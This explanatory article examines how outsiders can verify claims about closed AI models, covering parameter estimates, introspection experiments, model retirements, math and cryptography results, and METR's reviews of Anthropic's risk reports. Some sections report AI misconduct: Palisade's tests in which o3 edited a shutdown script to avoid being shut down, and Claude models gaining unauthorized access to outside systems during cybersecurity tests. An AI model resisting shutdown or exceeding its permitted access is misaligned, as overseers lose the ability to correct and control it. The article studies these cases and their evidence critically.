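Checking a paper before posting it is faster still, since the error never reaches a reader. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol found major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. That 1.5% is just two papers, and AI-written arguments may contain errors that another AI finds harder to spot. But many mathematicians say they now check their drafts with AI, which would explain at least part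 of the drop.

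## Why are claims about closed frontier models harder to check?

A coding agent can audit a paper in 40 minutes only if the materials behind it are available. The companies that make frontier models mostly publish a description of each model and sell access to its answers. Those answers alone are enough to check some claims quickly, but not claims about what is inside a model, how a company trained it, or how it behaved before release.

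### How large is GPT-5.5?

Anyone can find the size of an open-weight model by counting the weights, also called parameters, in the downloaded file. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, soon estimated it at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the estimate circulated on Twitter.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, started from the fact that a model can't work out the year in which a provincial university opened. It must have stored the answer, and earlier research suggests that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual knowledge. A model that knows more obscure facts should therefore be larger. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Portugal to the specialties of little-known computer scientists. Li then put them to 89 open models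 with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.132

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. Under this formula, a model ten times as large should score 14.7 percentage points higher. Solving for *N* gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. A score of about 72% gives an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters. Each extra percentage point raises the estimate by 17%, so small errors in the score change it a great deal. The 9.7 trillion estimate for GPT-5.5 was also six times the size of the largest model Li had used to fit the line.

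Two readers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the released code and found that its scoring did not match the paper. A right answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. According to the paper, a model's score at any level of difficulty could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. Suppose a small model gets 10 of 200 hard questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines the rest. It should score −70%, but the code would record 0.

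The floor mostly helped small models, which guess more. Models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion averaged 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. Raising the small models' scores made the line relating score to size too flat. On a flatter line, GPT-5.5's lead over the open models corresponds to a much larger difference in size.

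Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer was "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica have capes with the same name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Each critic spent eight to ten hours on the work, with a lot of help from coding agents, and they credited the released code for their speed.

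They presented the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the method depends too much on arbitrary choices, not as the true size. Li largely agreed and tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. The resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The revised paper calibrates on 93 models and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the question of a floor.

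| Calculation | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative scores raised to zero | Questions removed | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's original | 1 point | Yes | 0 | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1 point | No | 131 | 1.5 trillion |
| Li's revision | None | Not applicable | 89 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) |

The range in the last row is a 90% prediction interval. It includes the original estimate, and the critics' figure is at its lower edge.

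The open models' sizes are known, but a good fit to their scores isn't enough to show which calculation is best. In the original calculation, which included the floor, size explained 92% of the variation in those scores, compared with 82% after the critics removed the floor. But Li found that changing the penalty barely affected the fit while changing the estimates for some developers two- or threefold. Calculations that agree about the open models can disagree badly about GPT-5.5, and only two points in the calibration are above a trillion parameters.

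The method also makes large errors on individual models. It put Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion. Li suspects that Nvidia's later training raised Nemotron's score and that Scout refused questions it could have answered. We know about these errors only because the models' weights are public. The estimate for GPT-5.5 could be just as far off, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell.

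The calibration assumes that companies train on roughly similar text, so a model trained on more text about obscure universities would seem larger than it is. Since OpenAI doesn't publish its training text, outsiders can't adjust for this.

Li's revised method can be partly checked. OpenAI (2026) states in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more computation per answer. The method gives 5.3 trillion for GPT-5.5 Pro and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. These estimates are reassuringly close, but comparing them would not reveal a bias that affects both equally.

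### Testing a claim about Claude on other models

Testing some claims requires access to a model's activations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude models could sometimes detect changes researchers had made to their activations. The researchers recorded the activations produced by a concept, such as text in all capitals, and subtracted those produced by neutral text. They then added the difference to the model's activations during a later conversation. In that conversation, they told the model that someone might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed this test about 20% of the time and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

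Outsiders can't repeat experiments that change Claude's activations, because Anthropic's service accepts text but gives them no way to make those changes. They can run such experiments on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and found that the results depended heavily on which layer they changed.

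| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The basic effect appears in other models, although 30 trials without a false alarm can't exclude a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. But the models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at detecting it. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think the models name the right concept when they do because the injection itself makes them more likely to talk about it.

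Their controls are another reason for caution, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at that layer, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect.

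Other teams got different results from different models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters nearly always denied that a concept had been injected. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried some information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this, too, could happen because the injection makes the concept more likely to appear.

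These experiments support the general claim that language models can detect such changes, but weaken the claim that models can identify what has changed. They don't directly test what Lindsey found in Claude. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the right concept, and perhaps Claude is better at this than Qwen. But Claude might also report having hands. Someone with Claude's weights could run that control in an afternoon, but nobody outside Anthropic can without the company's help.

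The choice of substitute matters here. Macar and Yang, whose advisers included Lindsey, report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that the ability is absent in open base models and emerges in later training, which is one of the things companies disclose least about. Lindsey told Transformer, for *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability "emerged without training", presumably meaning that nobody had trained Claude specifically for it. That may well be true, but an outsider would need Anthropic's training data to confirm it.

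### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

Putting one document before the question changed the 32-billion-parameter model's detection rate more than a hundredfold. In most chatbots, the developer also puts a system prompt before every question, which tells the model how to behave and which users usually can't see. Two people who ask the same question a week apart may therefore be testing the model with different system prompts without knowing it. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the model's programming interface (API), where they can write their own instructions, but then they may not be testing the product that the public uses.

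Many developers also hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Liu and colleagues could correct DeepSeek's claim about an "aha moment" by counting phrases such as "let's think again", because they could read everything the open models wrote. They could not have done this with o1, since a summary may leave out such phrases or add new ones.

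Trying to get around a restriction on a closed model can break its terms of use. Soon after o1 came out, users who had asked it about its reasoning reported that OpenAI had emailed them to warn that they could lose access. OpenAI's terms also forbid using outputs to develop competing models, which could rule out a replication that trains a new model on them. Such rules can discourage a cautious university even if the company rarely enforces them.

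### Models that change or disappear

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing code. Roughly a hundred papers had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available to them through a special program, but the episode showed that one company's decision could make many results impossible to reproduce.

Companies now routinely retire models. In *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later*, Wheeler (2026) reran all 264 code examples from a book on language models about six months after its release and found that three of the models had been retired. One was Claude Opus 4, which provided half of the evidence for Lindsey's 20%. Anthropic presumably still has the weights, but its customers can no longer query the model. Wheeler also found that newer reasoning models often don't accept a temperature of 0, the setting that makes answers as repeatable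 as possible.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services offering Llama models against the weights Meta had published and, as Li recounts, found that 11 gave detectably different answers. A customer who suspects that GPT-5.5 has changed has no published weights to test it against and can only compare its answers with old ones, if anyone saved them.

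Developers can easily answer criticism of a model by pointing to its replacement. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study which found that people often got wrong health advice from AI. The study tested GPT-4o and two other models, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. The newer model may be better, but a critic has to repeat the study to find out, and another model may be released before the new study is finished.

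### Unreleased models and selected evidence

Customers can test a released model until it is withdrawn, but some of the most important claims are about models they never get to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's models as of July 15. The most capable of them overall was an internal model that the report calls only "Model 2". If Anthropic had been wrong about its abilities, no customer could have used the model's output to show the error.

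Claims about closed frontier models are harder to check because the public depends on the evidence a developer chooses to publish, and even an honest developer can choose badly. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It reported this incident on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

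The count was corrected after 41 days, which is fast for a scientific correction. But only Anthropic had the transcripts, so only Anthropic could correct it, and it found the error because an outside group was about to look.

### What private access changes

METR has also reviewed the August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on an internal version that included material left out of the public one. The reviewers assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

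Some examples in the withheld material led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

The public now knows which way the hidden evidence points but still can't examine it. Readers who doubt METR's review can't check it themselves, as they can check Ken Schutte's correction of the gzip paper by running the code. The review is still much better than the developer's account alone, since METR has less reason to make Anthropic look good. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

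The review appeared on October 20, about three months after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had released newer models.

Access has since grown. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that the company would have no veto over what they publish. In November METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that second judgment.

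Reviewers' greater access did not give readers more evidence. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could report its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have disagreed with METR if they had seen it.

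Private access can also lead a company to change its public claims. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version.

### Waiting for open models to catch up

Critics without private access to a closed model can sometimes wait for an open-weight model with the same ability. If the claim is that the best closed model can now do something no earlier model could, outsiders can't study that ability in detail until then. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models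 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

These gaps set a rough minimum delay for any check that needs both frontier ability and open weights. Suppose a company announced on December 1 that its newest public model had learned to tell when it was being tested, and that no weaker model could. Critics could expect an open model of similar overall ability around early March. If the claim were about breaking into computer networks, they might have to wait until June or July. They would still need to run the experiment, and the largest open models are expensive to run.

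Both figures are averages over many tasks, so a particular ability could reach open models sooner or much later. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed models that nobody outside can use, and the wait is longer for claims about those. The open model is still only a substitute for the closed one, which may have an ability the open model lacks, as with Claude and introspection.

Waiting for future open models won't help researchers check some claims, such as those about how many parameters GPT-5.5 has or what happened in Anthropic's tests in January. A larger open model would improve Li's calibration, but only OpenAI could confirm the parameter count.

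### Why developers keep things private

Developers mainly cite competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly commercial, but a company worried about a dangerous race could also give it. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it cited competitive advantage, user experience, and wanting to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble without training it to look acceptable.

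The safety argument for withholding parts of a model is strongest for its weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards meant to reduce misuse, and many safeguards work only while the company controls access. Someone with the weights could run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The argument that secrecy prevents misuse is much weaker for a parameter count. Knowing whether GPT-5.5 has 1.5 or 9.7 trillion parameters would hardly help a criminal, though it would help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run. Outsiders couldn't verify a published count, but they could test Li's method against it.

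## Which claims about closed models can still be checked within days?

A claim about a closed model can be checked quickly only if outsiders have the evidence behind it, but that evidence often doesn't include the model itself. When a closed model writes a proof, for example, anyone who has the proof can check it without using the model. Outsiders can't confirm how many parameters GPT-5.5 has, because only OpenAI has the number.

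A mathematician can check whether a model's proof is correct, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, what hints people gave it, or whether its training data contained something similar. Announcements of AI discoveries usually make claims about both the result and how the model produced it.

### One sign error, three manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model that the public could not use. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that failed with it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they describe as normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

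A reader who can follow the argument needs only a copy of it to find a wrong sign. Access to the model's weights would not have made the error easier to find.

The number of errors found so far is a poor guide to how many there are, since nobody could have read 722 research papers closely in four days. The papers also depend on one another. One of the most important presents a 62-page proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed those results, so a reader could find every step of the proof sound and still not know whether the theorem was true.

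### An attack on HAWK

Cryptography produced an even clearer case that summer. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would become a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

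Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. If a scheme should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break and an attack halves the number of bits, breaking it takes 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The scheme's specification is public and the attack is a procedure, so a cryptographer can work through the reasoning and count the steps without having to trust the attacker.

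Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The people who checked it did not need to repeat that work or have the prompts given to Claude, one of which included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" (Willison, 2026). The check may have taken longer than the single day suggests, because researchers often warn a scheme's designers before publishing an attack. Still, the designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that it works.

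### What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Mathematicians can also write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to verify every step. A sign error that breaks the argument makes this check fail. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

Such a proof shows that the formal statement follows from the accepted rules of mathematics, but the statement may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *x* − 5 = 0 has several solutions, including *x* = 3. The proof is valid, but someone who read the statement as ordinary arithmetic would wrongly conclude that 3 − 5 = 0 there too.

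As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking that they match takes much less work than reading the proofs. For example, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a number theorist could check it quickly. A problem in a field with no standard definitions in Lean would take longer, because the reader would have to check the new definitions too.

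Publishing a formal statement can also narrow a claim. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI made the announcement on a press call before outsiders had seen a proof, and the paper and Lean files then narrowed the claim. OpenAI had proved that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on it. Whether this can happen without an external force is a separate question that needs its own proof, and readers could see from the public files which of the two OpenAI had answered.

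### Who had the idea first?

A proof can be correct even if the claims published with it about the problem's history are false. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had produced a Lean proof for each. OpenAI also said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade.

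Mathematicians disputed the originality of OpenAI's new mathematical results within days. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Its proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but presented it as new. Another result showed that not every group, a basic structure in algebra, can be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its main step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported the criticism on August 6. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

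A Lean file could not have revealed this, because Lean doesn't check who thought of a step. The critics needed only the manuscript and the earlier literature. Thomas Bloom had already caught OpenAI overstating how new its results on the Erdős problems were. The critics caught it doing so again, though this time the proofs themselves were new. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, lists unreliable proofs and missing attribution as separate risks, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

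Miller went further and told Scientific American that OpenAI was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way". The manuscript can't show that, because a model might reuse an argument from its training data or derive it independently, and the two proofs could look the same. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who criticized the result about groups, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity. Outsiders could establish that a citation was missing, but they would have needed OpenAI's internal records to find out why.

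The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result depends even more on private records. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems with the help of several AI models. He said they had key results on August 15 and a proof verified in Lean a week later. OpenAI said it began its effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that two famous problems had been solved, and had its result on September 5. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster had heard that information about the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, and the people involved gave conflicting accounts of their private conversations. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumors had been circulating among mathematicians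 before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Knowing that a problem is solvable can help someone solve it, and knowing roughly how it was solved helps more. OpenAI's system ran about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Those messages and the instructions that started the run would help readers learn what hints the agents had, which they can't learn by checking the finished proof.

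### How often does the model fail?

Terence Tao's complaint that AI's failures in mathematics go unannounced applies to OpenAI's ten results. Willison noticed in August that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. In October OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and reported progress on 372 of them, or 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%.

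Outsiders can check the 372 one at a time, but must take the 4,000 on trust. They also can't tell how much of the drop from 45% comes from harder problems. Publishing the list of problems before the run would have let anyone count the failures.

OpenAI has released a little evidence about how the model works. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and an average cost equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot plan. Ten summaries from 372 results are too few to judge what is typical, especially as OpenAI chose them. The company also says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so the average is probably a poor guide to the cost of its most impressive theorem.

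### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Critics can respond quickly to a claim about a closed model's behavior if the researchers publish their questions and the model's answers, and faster still if the developer keeps the same version available. Such a claim rests on a sample of the model's answers, and the model may answer differently the next day.

On July 18, 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou posted *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The June version seemed much worse at two tasks, which appeared to confirm what many users already suspected, that OpenAI had let the model get worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published a reanalysis the next day.

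The first task was to say whether a number was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that couldn't recognize primes would have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on numbers that were not prime and found that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "not prime". The drop in accuracy came from this change in the default guess.

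The second task was to write short programs. The study counted an answer as a success if the whole answer ran as code, and the share that did fell from 52% to 10%. The published answers showed that the share fell because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. A chat window uses these marks to display code neatly, but they cause an error if someone runs them as part of the program. The study had not tested whether the code inside the marks was correct. The new formatting was still a real problem in June for developers whose software expected bare code.

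Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summarized that they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, but that its responses to certain prompts had changed. Users needed slightly different prompts to get the old performance. GPT-4 might still have become worse at something the study didn't measure.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include as many composite numbers as primes.

| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
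|---|---|---|
| Primes only (original study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites (revised study) | 84% | 51% |
| Answers that ran as code without editing | 52% | 10% |

The revised scores support the critics' main point, since most of the apparent collapse disappeared. But they don't fit the stronger claim that both versions were guessing, because the March version scored 84% on the balanced test, where always answering "prime" would score 50%. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. That could be a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability, and the right prompt might still bring the ability out. Narayanan and Kapoor had said something similar about prompts in general.

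The critics needed the study's questions and answers and access to both versions of GPT-4, but not its weights. OpenAI still offered both versions to developers under dated names. Without the March version, the critics could have shown that the test was badly designed, but not what the model did with composite numbers.

A paper's questions alone are sometimes enough to raise serious doubts about its result. In August 2023 a paper in the journal *Public Choice*, *More Human than Human*, reported that ChatGPT had a left-leaning political bias. Narayanan and Kapoor put the paper's statements to the chatbot, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and traced the result partly to the format. The paper had used multiple-choice questions and an extra trick that pushed the model to give an opinion. ChatGPT may respond quite differently to ordinary users, who don't apply that pressure.

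### Did models resist being shut down?

Wording was also at the center of a dispute about AI safety. On May 24, 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, announced on X that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Palisade had given models a computer they could control and a series of easy math problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, which Palisade had instructed them to allow. A model could instead edit the shutdown script to do nothing and then finish the problems.

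In 100 runs each, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script 7 times, codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. When Palisade removed the instruction to allow the shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9. These samples are small enough that a model with a true rate of about 3% could still score 0 in 100.

Many people took the results as a sign that AI models wanted to survive. Palisade published a fuller account on July 5, and nine days later Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind posted *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the model had been told to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from completing them, but not which instruction mattered more. When they reran the experiment with a sentence saying that allowing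 the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared.

Palisade had released its prompts and transcripts, so the critics could change one sentence of the prompt and keep everything else the same. They worked for a rival AI company and tested OpenAI's models, including o3, through the same service as any other customer.

Palisade replied with many more experiments. The expanded version of *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Clearer and stronger instructions made a large difference, as the critics had argued. But some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in up to 97% of trials. Surprisingly, models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the original result, but not all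 of the later ones.

The later results still don't show that any model wants to survive. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to remove obstacles, including a shutdown script. Palisade suggested that training on mathematics and programming problems might have this effect. But the Guardian reported in October 2025 that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would "never run again", which is harder to explain by rewards for finishing tasks. Such a dramatic message may also make a model imitate the AI characters in its training text. Outsiders can keep changing the prompt and measuring what the model does. To find out which kind of training caused the behavior, they would need to compare versions of o3 from before and after each training stage, and only OpenAI has those.

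### A new enzyme system and a private conversation

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Other biologists can examine this finding without Claude by looking at the same kinds of genetic sequences, comparing the enzymes with known ones and testing them in a laboratory. The laboratory tests may be slow, and the system's function was still unknown in early October.

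The dispute that followed was mostly about how Anthropic reached the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). In the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

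If the Copenhagen team published its earlier work with reliable dates, outsiders could judge how similar the two findings were and which came first. Two groups that search the same databases for the same kind of enzyme may well find the same thing, so similarity would not show that one influenced the other.

Outsiders can sometimes infer what a closed model saw in training. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a test in which GPT-4 solved every programming problem from before September 5, 2021 and none from after it. This is good evidence that the model had memorized solutions to the older problems. The method needs many similar questions with known dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor could not be sure whether GPT-4 had also memorized answers to the law and medical exams it took.

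No such series exists for a single enzyme system. If Claude couldn't describe the Copenhagen work when asked, that would prove little, because a model may use something from its training without being able to recite it. A complete record of what people told the 950 agents would show how much those people guided the search, and the training data would show whether it included the Copenhagen team's conversations. Only Anthropic could produce either.

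## Why do claims from expensive training runs stand longer?

Outsiders would struggle to test some of a company's claims about a model even if the company published every record it had, because the only direct test is to train the model again. If a developer reports that a new method improved its largest model, a critic with the code and logs could check them for mistakes. But finding out how the model would have turned out without the method requires paying for a second training run.

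### The price of a second run

Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, this run would cost about $139 million, and 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to finish it. It would take about 320,000 times as many GPU-hours as the experiment on a small Qwen model, which took 216. If the chips did half as much useful work per hour, the time and cost would double.

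Many leading models need less than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some data on the company's training runs on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter there, lowered an earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some Claude Opus models, but noted that since the figure covers only "most" models, the strongest Claude models could still have used more.

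A single rerun often wouldn't be enough to check a claim. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models. To tell whether a small gain came from a new method or from luck, researchers need several runs with the method and several without it. Five of each would cost about $1.4 billion at 10²⁶ operations per run, compared with $1,300 to $7,900 for the small Qwen model.

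Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It could afford to repeat a large training run a few times, but the repeats would use chips that could be training its next model. So even developers probably don't repeat their largest runs enough to know how much of a result is luck.

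### Chinchilla

Developers who can afford only one large run plan it with many small ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They wanted to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. They found that a model twice as large needs twice as much text. They then used this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

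The researchers derived the rule in three ways. For the third, they fitted a formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text.

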